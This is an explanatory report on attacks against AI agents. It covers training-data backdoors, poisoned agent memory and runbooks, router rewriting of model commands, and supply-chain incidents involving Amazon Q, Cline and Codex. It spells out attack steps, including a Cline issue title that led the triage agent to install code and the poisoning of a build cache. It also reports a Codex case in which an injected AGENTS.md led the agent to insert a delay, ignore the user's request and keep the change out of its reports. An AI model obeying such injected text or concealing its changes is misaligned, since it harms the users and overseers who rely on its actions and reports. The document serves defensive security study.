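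The only useful filtering result came from AprielGuard, on web traces that contained an open prompt injection. It would have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces in place. Boisvert and colleagues argue that 380 would still be enough for an attack, because 225 poisoned traces had produced a measurable backdoor in their earlier web test. However, the attack only began to work at 225, and that test used a different kind of trigger, so the filter might have weakened the backdoor considerably.

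Checking the trained agent's inputs and actions did little to stop the attacks. Meta's LlamaFirewall reduced attack success in the web tests from about 92% to 85%, and neither LlamaFirewall nor Granite Guardian reduced the 100% success rate in the customer-service tests.

Another approach is to inspect the model. The Watch the Weights method compares a fine-tuned model with the original and flags inputs that strongly activate the changes. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and all the ordinary web tasks, because the examples that defined normal behaviour were too different from the agent's real work. An operations team would face the same difficulty, since an agent is most needed when something unusual has happened.

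Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover poisoned examples that a model has memorised and work out the trigger from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is promising, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The scanner mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss one that depends on context, such as a payment fault during a sale.

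An investigator might also learn what a trigger is about without finding its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a specific deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. At the shop, a similar result might lead engineers to search the ticket archive for phrases about baskets and ledgers.

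Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity can sometimes detect when a backdoor takes effect, even if the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled tests in which such classifiers scored above 99% on a measure of how well they rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Methods that need access to a model's internals would be of little use to customers who can reach the model only through a vendor's service.

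Digital signatures and records of a model's origin can show that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, but a publisher could unknowingly sign a backdoored model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) similarly concludes that such records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

### What an attacker still has to arrange

To attack a production system this way, an attacker has to get poisoned data selected for training, have the backdoor survive later training, and make the trigger appear when the agent can do the intended damage. In the experiments, the researchers usually put the poison in the training data and the trigger in the test themselves, so a 97% success rate doesn't measure an attacker's chances of doing either.

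How hard it is to get poisoned data into training depends on how the company builds its agent. An attacker who posts false runbooks online may never learn whether a model developer used them. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own tickets is easier to target, because far fewer poisoned examples may be enough.

Later training may be less of an obstacle, since ordinary clean training often leaves backdoors in place. Replacing the model would remove a backdoor in its weights, but the poisoned tickets would still be in the archive. The shop could plant the contractor's backdoor again by fine-tuning the new model on them.

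A rare trigger phrase lets the attacker decide when the backdoor takes effect, but the attacker has to get the phrase in front of the agent. They could do this by causing errors, as in AIOpsDoom, unless a defence such as AIOpsShield replaced the visitor's text with a neutral label. An ordinary trigger, such as a common file path, wouldn't have to be delivered and would probably pass through that defence. But it could set off the harmful repair during the shop's own tests, or on a day when the attacker wasn't ready.

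Most attackers would probably find false telemetry easier to use than poisoning, since it requires no access to training data. Poisoning becomes more attractive if the target's model has learned to reject false diagnoses, or if the attacker wants to compromise many companies that use the same model.

None of the studies discussed here documents a real operations agent compromised through poisoned training data. Boisvert and colleagues and Huang and colleagues worked in simulated environments, Hu and colleagues used invented file paths, and Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a harmful rollback could look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Engineers who recreated the fault without the trigger might see the agent choose the right repair.

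## Poisoned memory, runbooks and model connections

An attacker can corrupt an agent's decisions without changing its model. They can plant a false record among the old incidents and runbooks the agent consults, or control a relay that carries messages between the agent and the model. Either way, the model would behave normally if engineers tested it alone.

### How an agent finds an old repair

An agent's memory may hold thousands of past incidents, too many for the model to read during an outage, so the agent retrieves only the few most similar to the current one. A program called an embedder turns each record into a vector (a list of numbers), giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The new alert is also turned into a vector, and the agent retrieves the records whose vectors are closest to the alert's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|),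 which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the bicycle-parts shop used vectors of only three numbers, standing for payment errors, recent releases and full disks. Real vectors are long, and their numbers have no obvious meaning. An alert about payment errors soon after a release might become (0.8, 0.6, 0). A saved incident at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to that alert, while a disk fault at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of only 0.36. The agent would pass the first incident to the model as an example to follow.

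The score depends only on resemblance, so a false record ranks as high as a true one that describes the same symptoms. The agent can also retrieve the false record every time those symptoms recur.

### Who can write to the memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment on this weakness in agents that drove cars, answered questions and handled medical records. The attacker could add a few entries to the agent's memory, each pairing an ordinary request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as stopping the car suddenly.

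The researchers used an automatic search to find good triggers. It favoured phrases that placed requests containing them close to one another and far from ordinary requests. The planted records were then the nearest match when the trigger appeared, and rarely came up otherwise.

Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the memory, but the agents retrieved them in 82% of attempts. The whole attack succeeded in 63%. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better than the 63%.

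A shared runbook library may suit this attacker better than an agent's private memory, because many employees and suppliers can often edit it. The attacker might not need a trigger. If they changed the shop's procedure for payment errors to "return to release 39", the agent would find that instruction whenever payments failed, and the shop has told the agent to follow its runbooks. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues didn't test runbooks for live systems.

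*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA. The attacker needs only an ordinary user account, without write access, on an agent whose users share one memory.

In the medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now saved under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up patient B and saves the exchange. The attacker keeps asking, shortening the note each time, until the memory holds a normal question about patient A followed by the false reasoning. When another user asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and copies their reasoning.

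Across shopping, medical and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the false records entered the memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues assumed that an agent uses user feedback to decide whether to save an exchange, which would let an attacker approve their own false records.

Outsiders can't normally chat with a company's operations agent. To use MINJA against the shop, an attacker would probably need a stolen employee account.

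### Records that imitate past successes

Operations agents save repairs that worked. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) designed an attack that exploits this practice. They wrote 10 false records of successful work and labelled them "validated" and "safe". One recommended replacing data checks with a function that always passes, and another downloaded and ran a remote script.

The attacker gave a data-analysis agent using GPT-4o a document containing a block of code. When the agent ran the code, it built a memory containing the 10 false records and 100 harmless ones. Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false. Random selection would have retrieved only about four false records.

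The agent combined two searches, one by meaning and one by shared words, so a false record only had to rank well in one. But the researchers wrote both the records and the requests by hand, which may have made the matches unusually close.

Srivastava and He conclude that the agent drifted towards unsafe shortcuts, but their figures cover only what it retrieved, not what it did afterwards. The attack also requires the agent to run code from a stranger's document, and an attacker who can arrange that could do plenty of harm without altering its memory.

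### A repair saved on Monday and reused on Friday

An attacker could get the shop's agent to record a false success without having write access or an account. On Monday, they send bad requests that cause a burst of payment errors and put a note in the error log blaming a fault introduced in release 40. The agent believes the note and rolls the checkout service back from release 42 to release 39. The attacker then stops sending the bad requests, so the alert clears. The agent saves a record that payment errors followed a new release, were caused by a fault introduced in release 40, and were resolved by returning to release 39.

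On Tuesday, an engineer notices the old release, deploys release 42 again and deletes the planted log lines. Nobody looks in the agent's memory.

On Friday, the shop deploys release 43, which has a real fault that makes payments fail. The correct repair is to return to release 42. But the agent searches its memory, finds that the same symptoms ended on Monday after a return to release 39, and makes that repair again. Payments recover because release 39 doesn't contain release 43's fault, but the return also reopens the flaw that exposes card numbers, and the agent saves the repair to its memory as a second success.

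AIOpsShield, the defence that hides visitors' text in telemetry, could have removed the attacker's note on Monday. By Friday, the agent has rewritten the attacker's claim in its own words and stored it outside the logs, so AIOpsShield has nothing to remove. If the shop requires approval for rollbacks, the engineer on duty will see that the same repair worked four days earlier, which makes the rollback look safer.

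But the attacker gives up control of the timing. They can't know that release 43 will fail on Friday, so they would have to keep checking the shop's website to see when the flaw returns.

### Following one poisoned result through later sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence on agents that do office work, travel booking, banking and team messaging. The attacker adds text to a single tool result in one session and does nothing more. The agent continues with ordinary tasks, starting each with a fresh context plus whatever it retrieves from memory.

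The researchers, from Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, built 155 sequences of tasks and ran them with five open-source memory systems. In 31 of the sequences, they first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations on average, to see whether the poison would get lost among them. They counted a run as affected only if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session, so obeying the text when first reading it wasn't enough.

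All five memory systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Yang and colleagues then had a second model revise the attacker's text, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. This raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

They also distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned record, from propagation, in which later sessions write the poison into new records. Both occur in the shop example. An engineer who deleted Monday's record would leave Friday's in place, and Friday's looks more trustworthy because it describes a real fault that the repair fixed.

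### Labels, expiry and review

A provenance label records where information came from. A label on Monday's record could show that its diagnosis rested on text from a customer's failed search and that no engineer had confirmed it. The agent might then use the record to decide what to investigate, but not to choose a repair.

Memory systems tend to lose such information when they merge and shorten old records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

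In the paper's own tests, logging a memory write took a median of only 15.2 microseconds and about 500 bytes. Deciding how much authority a memory deserves takes more computation because it requires another call to a model. That model reads the same untrusted text and could be misled by the same false diagnosis.

The software that fetched the text also has to supply the label. In another study the paper cites, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

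Most of the shop's incident records draw on some customer text. If any untrusted text makes a whole record untrusted, the agent could use little of its memory. Labelling each claim separately would keep more of its memory usable, since the recorded time of an error can be reliable even when the explanation isn't.

Srivastava and He propose, but didn't test, a defense in which agents sign each successful experience with a secret key and ignore unsigned records. This should stop records that someone else wrote into the memory. It wouldn't stop MINJA or the shop's attacker, because in both cases the agent writes the false record itself and would sign it.

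Expiry limits how long a false record can do harm. But 30 days is far too long in the shop's example, and three days would remove most of a memory's usefulness. Friday's repair also creates a new record with a new date, so the shop would have to count the limit from the date of the original evidence.

Withdrawing a record when events contradict it may work better. The same paper cites research in which memories that only grew did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy. At the shop, Tuesday's redeployment undid the repair. If that had automatically withdrawn the memory of the repair's success, the agent would have had no false example on Friday.

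An engineer could instead review every record before the agent reuses it, but this takes a lot of time at a large company. Microsoft's reported 35,000 incidents in nine months come to about 128 a day, so five minutes on each would take nearly 11 hours of work daily. A company could review only records that recommend a security-relevant change, such as a downgrade, and let the agent reuse the rest.

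### Information lost during an investigation

An agent also passes information from one step of an investigation to the next. When the text becomes too long for the model, the agent replaces older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites one set of tests in which these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the limits users had set.

Suppose an engineer tells the shop's agent never to go below release 40. An attacker could fill the logs with long error messages to force the agent to summarise early, and the summary might omit that rule. The agent could then break the rule without anyone telling it to. In the same tests, storing such limits separately from the summary preserved most of them.

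Deleting text may not fully remove its influence either. Servers that run models often cache the results of earlier calculations to save time. In 25 of 63 cases in another cited study, cached results from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision, even though the text was gone. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Engineers who rerun an investigation after removing a planted log line should therefore start a new session.

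Researchers tested a program that records every such transfer of information, using 120 faulty runs and 120 normal ones. It detected 98.3% of the faults, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. The researchers chose the kinds of fault and designed the records to expose them, so a real attack might be harder to detect. The comparison still suggests that a log of tool calls alone is a poor way to trace the source of a bad decision.

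### Changing a command after the model has chosen it

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a relay that forwards requests to one or more model providers. Companies use routers to manage access keys and costs, or to switch to another model when one is unavailable.

The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router holds everything passing between the two connections as readable text, so a malicious router can change a rollback to release 41 into a rollback to release 39. The altered command still has the right format, and it arrives over a valid encrypted connection from the address that the shop's engineers configured.

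Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers from online storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers sent a coding agent's traffic through each router, ran every returned command in an isolated environment and watched for suspicious activity.

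Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. In another test, someone used bait AWS credentials after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had exposed.

Two of the nine hid their behaviour. One waited for 50 requests before changing anything. The other acted only when an agent was running commands without approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have been set to act only under conditions the tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded private company routers, so 9 in 428 is a poor estimate of the risk from an established gateway.

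A trustworthy router can also forward traffic to a malicious one. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, and other people's relay services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran commands without human approval. The users had configured only the first router in the chain and probably didn't know the decoys were part of it.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

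The shop could avoid unknown operators by running its own router, but it would then depend on the router's software. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source program that many teams use for this, in March 2026. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues attribute the compromise to a confusion between software packages, while other reports trace it to a stolen publishing credential. Liu and colleagues treat it as a case in which attackers could have rewritten every command passing through the router, but this doesn't establish that they changed any.

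LiteLLM was more specific in its own disclosure of a separate flaw, CVE-2026-84377, for which it released fixes in August 2026. Any logged-in user could make the proxy send its provider credentials, the keys a company uses to pay for its models, to an address of their choosing. The disclosure that Crosley quotes doesn't mention one user being able to alter another's commands.

### Why a well-behaved model can't prevent this

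Safety training affects what a model writes, but the router changes the command afterwards. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered commands from five models on the way back to the agent. On one set of agent tasks, they redirected the agent 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection typed directly into the request. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, which a rewrite doesn't require.

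The model might detect at the next step that the agent had installed release 39 instead of 41. But the model's reply and the agent's report both pass through the router, which could change "39" back to "41" in the report before it reaches the model.

Human review may not help much either. Luo and colleagues had the router send its altered draft back to the same model, which rewrote the explanation to match the new command in its usual style. An engineer at the shop could therefore receive a fluent argument for release 39, written by the model the shop chose.

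Filters on the agent's side did little better. The researchers tested four other defences with Claude Opus 4.6. The most effective still let 45.6% of the attacks through, and it cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 87.2% to 48.3%. A valid rollback command contains nothing malicious for a filter to detect, so the agent needs a way to verify that the model issued it.

### What a signed response would fix

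A provider could attach a digital signature to each command, using a secret key the router doesn't have. If the router changed the release number, the signature would no longer match and the agent would refuse the command. Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c. It signs four things:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session, t the step, q the agent's request, and c the model's command. The function κ puts each message into a standard form, because honest routers often change spacing or the order of fields. H then reduces the result to a short fingerprint. A small program beside the agent calculates the same values and runs the command only if they match. It is also configured in advance to require signatures on certain connections, so the router can't bypass the check by removing a signature.

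In their tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167% to response time.

Including the request in the signature matters a great deal for an operations agent. If the provider signed only the command, the router could leave the command alone and put a false diagnosis into the logs on their way to the model. The model would then choose release 39, and the provider would correctly sign that choice. According to Crosley, the signature that Liu and colleagues propose covers only the model's name, the command, the reason the model stopped and a one-time number from the agent. That signature would miss this attack, whereas sign-c would detect that the model had received a different request from the one the agent sent.

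A valid signature doesn't show that a decision is sound. If a false log line reaches the agent before it sends its request and leads the model to issue a bad command, that command will still be validly signed. Signing alone also doesn't stop a router from reading credentials, although sign-c can encrypt messages too. A router can still refuse to forward messages, which is easy to notice but could leave the shop without its agent during an outage.

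Providers would also have to adopt the scheme, and Liu and colleagues found none that protected commands this way. An article by the software vendor Airia, *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, reports that OpenAI doesn't sign its responses and that Anthropic signs the model's extended reasoning but not its commands.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no help from providers. The router handles readable text only inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or change. Before sending anything, the agent's computer checks that the enclave is running the expected code. This design added about six milliseconds per request and blocked all the router attacks in the paper's tests.

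The enclave also avoids a problem with signatures that arrive at the end of a response: some agents start acting before then, so the check could come too late. It protects each part of the response in transit, but the company has to review the enclave's code and trust the hardware. Like signing, it doesn't protect against a model that has chosen the wrong repair.

### Poisoned memory and malicious relays compared

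| | Poisoned memory or runbook | Malicious relay |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An input that the agent saves, an account that shares its memory, or permission to edit runbooks | Control of any router between the agent and the model |
| Control over the repair | Depends on a similar incident and on the model following the record | Can write the exact command, within the agent's permissions |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the record and any later records based on it | Until the company changes the route, though stolen credentials may still work |
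| Visibility | The false record stays in the memory, where engineers can read it | The agent's log shows only the altered command; the provider's copy would show the original |

A relay gives the attacker more precise control than poisoned memory, but a company can prevent that attack by connecting directly to its model provider. Poisoned memory is less reliable but much harder to avoid, because an agent that learns from incidents has to save something about them. It also leaves better evidence, since an engineer who knows which records the agent retrieved can find Monday's false success. With a relay, the shop's own logs can't show that the model originally chose release 41.

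None of the experiments described here attacked an operations agent. The router studies mostly used coding agents and general office tasks. The attack mechanisms apply fairly directly to operations agents, because they also retrieve old cases and receive commands as structured text. Success rates may differ, since they depend on the agent's memory system, permissions and approval steps.

An attacker could also combine a malicious router with poisoned memory. If the router changed one rollback to release 39 and the alert cleared, the agent might save that repair as a success. Even if the shop replaced the router the next day, the agent would still have the record.

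## Amazon Q and Cline: attacks through the software supply chain

An attacker can also reach an agent through the software that a company builds or installs. A software supply chain is everything that goes into a release, including source code, outside packages, build machines and the credentials for publishing it. In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, another coding assistant, probably after deceiving an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. Neither assistant is an operations agent, but these were real attacks on widely used software.

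### How the prompt entered Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant. One version runs as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. AWS develops the extension in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and anyone can propose a change.

AWS used its own CodeBuild service to build some proposed changes automatically. CodeBuild needs an access token for the repository, and *CodeBreach*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the token sits in the build machine's memory by default. AWS (2025) says researchers showed that code in a pull request could read the token during the build, and that the attacker had used this technique. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker could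 therefore use it to change the extension's code.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to date the changes. On Sunday 13 July, the attacker saved the prompt in a backup file, outside the code that normally goes into the extension. Twenty minutes later, they altered the packaging script to fetch this file and replace one of the extension's own files with it. The script did this only when building a production release, so test builds looked normal. The attacker also gave the change the same description as an earlier, harmless one.

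AWS's release process included the altered script in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July. AWS removed the change about 27 hours later and released version 1.85.0 early on 19 July, so 1.84.0 was the current version for about 31 hours.

### What the agent was meant to delete

The attacker prompted the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state", as quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists the targets as local files, cloud storage, virtual machines and the accounts that control access to a company's AWS resources.

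The injected code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent and give it the prompt. The attacker had set the agent to trust all its tools and run without asking the user anything, so a developer would have had no chance to refuse a deletion.

SC Media reports that the agent was meant to delete cloud resources with AWS's command-line tools. The stolen GitHub token gave the attacker access to AWS's code, but not to any customer's account. However, the command-line tools normally use the AWS credentials on the developer's computer, so the agent would presumably have acted with the developer's own permissions. The damage would therefore have depended on those permissions. Someone who could only read cloud resources might have lost just local files, while an administrator could have lost live servers.

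### Why AWS says the prompt did no damage

AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media broke the story. AWS said then that the problem hadn't affected any end users. Two days later, it revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed the malicious code, but that a syntax error had prevented the code from running.

Wiz says the code did run on users' machines. According to Tenable's entry for the security flaw *CVE-2025-8217*, the injected code started with the extension, but an error stopped it from successfully calling the command-line agent. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed the prompt.

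Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, doubted that the company could know that nothing had happened. He argued, as quoted in The Stack, that the prompt directed the agent to log its deletions in a file on the user's machine, where AWS couldn't see it. This is a weak objection to AWS's explanation, because every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same error and AWS could study any one of them. The objection would be stronger if the attacker had also planted something else.

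Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, asked about that possibility in the same article. He wanted AWS to say when the attacker stole the token, what else the token could reach and which other repositories were vulnerable. AWS has named two affected repositories, one for the extension and one for a toolkit for Microsoft .NET programmers.

The attacker told 404 Media that the prompt was deliberately defective, as a warning about AWS's security. Nobody can confirm this from the code, because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as a careless one. In either case, AWS's checks didn't keep the code out of the release. A more careful or malicious attacker could have used the same access to send developers a version that worked.

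AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code and withdrew version 1.84.0. It also made tokens harder to read from memory in some CodeBuild builds. It advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, and to remove write permission from build credentials where possible.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes faults in the filters meant to limit automatic builds to trusted contributors on four other repositories. Wiz's researchers created thousands of GitHub accounts until one received an ID number that passed the filter. According to ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could’ve caused supply chain chaos*, the researchers then used a build to obtain credentials with administrator rights over several AWS repositories.

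### From a public issue to Cline's publishing tokens

The Amazon Q attacker got in by stealing a token and needed the agent only to do the damage, whereas the Cline attacker got in through an agent.

Cline is an open-source programming assistant, available as an extension for several programming tools and as a command-line version. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent to give a first response to issues, which are users' public bug reports and requests for changes. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and could run commands on a temporary GitHub machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

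Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered how an attacker could get from such an issue to Cline's official releases. He published the method in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), and Cline gave its own account two weeks later in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

The attacker begins with an issue title, which Cline's software inserted directly into the agent's instructions. The attacker writes the title to look like an error message saying that the agent must install a helper package before it can continue. The package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, before the model can inspect it.

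The attacker's code is now running on the agent's machine, which can read Cline's code and write to issues but can't change the code or publish anything. However, the machine shares a cache with Cline's other automated jobs. The cache stores packages so that later jobs don't have to download them again.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an entry in the cache, but it deletes old entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine packages, then save malicious ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted old entries only once a day, which Khan says made the attack much harder.

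Every night, another job built a test version of Cline using packages from the cache. If the attacker had replaced those packages, the job would run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

Those tokens could also publish official releases. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's Visual Studio Code extension tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the test version also works for the official one. The same was true on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, because Cline published both versions under the same package name.

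After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. But that rule applied only to Cline's own release process, so someone with a stolen token could publish directly to the registry.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step. He ran the agent in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own access key, and it executed the planted code every time. He didn't poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens, though he had used the same caching technique in research on other projects.

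He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times. After getting no useful reply, he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

An attacker had probably used the method already. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before the disclosure, which Bargury investigated with the help of an AI tool. The issue's title closely resembled the ones in Khan's tests. Khan had left his test repository public, so the attacker could have copied the text from there.

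| Step | What Khan did | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to run planted code | Succeeded in a copy of the repository | Opened an issue on 28 January with a similar title |
| Replace packages in the cache | Described it | Nightly builds failed in an unusual way from 31 January to 3 February |
| Steal the publishing tokens | Described it | Someone claimed to have tokens on 10 February, and someone used one on 17 February |
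| Publish an unauthorised release | Described it | Cline confirms the release |

Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account behind the January issue carried out the whole attack. This is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for the middle steps is indirect. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have taken it, but says only that a third party used it.

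The same account had attacked a New Relic test repository a day earlier without deceiving a model. An automated job there inserted a proposed change's branch name into a command, so the attacker put a command in the branch name. Attackers were exploiting automation that handled strangers' text unsafely before companies added language models to it. The New Relic flaw is easier to fix than Cline's, because ordinary code can treat a branch name purely as data.

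### Eight hours of an unauthorised release

Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February but deleted the wrong npm token. The mistake wasn't obvious because the management page Cline checked showed no active tokens. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change besides the version number was an extra installation step that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. Cline's editor extensions weren't affected.

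Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, puts downloads at about 4,000. Rizwan's post-mortem for Cline gives no figure. The number of people affected could be smaller, because automated systems also download packages. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the package stayed available for most of the morning.

Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). But the attacker chose which package to install, and could have used the same token to publish a version of Cline that stole developers' passwords and cloud credentials.

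Cline removed the issue-handling agent and says any future version will be read-only and unable to run commands. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a signed record of the source code and build job that produced it.

The signed record would expose a release published with a stolen token, but only if users or the registry checked for the record. As with signed models, a valid record wouldn't rule out malicious code in an official build, so Cline also needed to keep the cache out of its release jobs.

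Large AI companies have made similar mistakes. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports on research that the security company Novee presented in August 2026. Novee's researchers attacked the three companies' coding agents in the companies' own GitHub repositories, with default settings. A GitHub issue led Anthropic's agent to run commands and expose credentials. Google rated the flaw in its agent's setup 10 out of 10 for severity. All three companies have since made changes.

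### Malicious code that writes the agent's instructions

An attacker can also redirect a coding agent by changing its instruction file. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file, in which developers explain how the project works and what rules an agent should follow. The agent treats the file as trusted guidance.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's security researchers wrote a small program that printed a greeting and depended on an outside library, which they had made malicious. They then asked Codex to change the greeting.

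When the library ran during the build, it checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, replaced AGENTS.md. The researchers used the new file to instruct the agent to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, ignore the user's request and keep the pause out of its reports. Codex added the pause and left the greeting unchanged. It also inserted a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the summary of the resulting pull request omitted the pause.

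NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI concluded in August that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency (an outside package that a program relies on), and it planned no changes. NVIDIA considers this fair, because the attack works only if the attacker's code is already running.

### What the agent adds

OpenAI's conclusion about the pause is convincing. The malicious library was part of the finished program, so it could have caused a five-minute delay without involving Codex. It could also have edited the program's source code during the build.

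The agent could still make such an attack last longer. If Codex writes the harmful change into the company's own code, the change remains after the company removes the library. It also arrives in a pull request from a tool that developers expect to make changes, with a summary that describes something harmless. A reviewer who read the changed lines would see the five-minute pause. OpenAI raised this with NVIDIA, which replied that manual review has limits. But NVIDIA's example doesn't test those limits, because the pause is easy to spot and nobody reviewed the change in the test.

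An agent can also read a particular program and tailor an attack to it. A library's author doesn't know which programs will use the library, so a fixed malicious change may not work in all of them. OpenAI pointed out that malicious code can already call a language model over the internet. But Codex had no internet access in NVIDIA's test, so the library would have had difficulty reaching any model other than the one already working on the project.

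The difference is biggest when the agent has permissions that the malicious code lacks. Suppose the bicycle-parts shop builds its software on a machine with no access to live servers. A malicious library running there can't roll anything back. But it could add an instruction to the project's instruction file to return to release 39 when payment errors occur. If the shop's operations agent reads that file during an outage, the attacker's instruction has reached a program with production access. This is an inference, since NVIDIA tested only a coding agent.

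OpenAI's reply therefore holds only when the agent has no more authority than the code that altered its instructions. Novee's later research on Codex supports this distinction. According to Underhill, the researchers used a writable AGENTS.md to carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated workflow to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. In doing so, it acknowledged that the file can carry an attack across a boundary. This doesn't contradict its earlier reply, which concerned a different attack.

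Configuration files can be dangerous even if no model reads them. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) discloses that software behind Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files. AWS says the developer had to mark the project as trusted when prompted. SC Media reports that such commands could have stolen active cloud credentials, and that AWS released a fix in May 2026. Even complete resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented such an attack, because the software ran the commands without any input from the model.

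### Why a build agent can reach production

An agent that handles bug reports or builds software may have no permission to change a live server. But live servers run the software that the build system produces, so an attacker who controls a build can get code into production without that permission.

Suppose the shop sets up an agent like Cline's to sort customers' bug reports, and gives it no access to the website or the card numbers. An attacker submits a false report that leads the agent to run the attacker's code, which replaces one of the packages stored for the next build. That night, the shop builds release 43 with the malicious package. In the morning, the deployment system uses its own valid credentials to install release 43 on the live servers.

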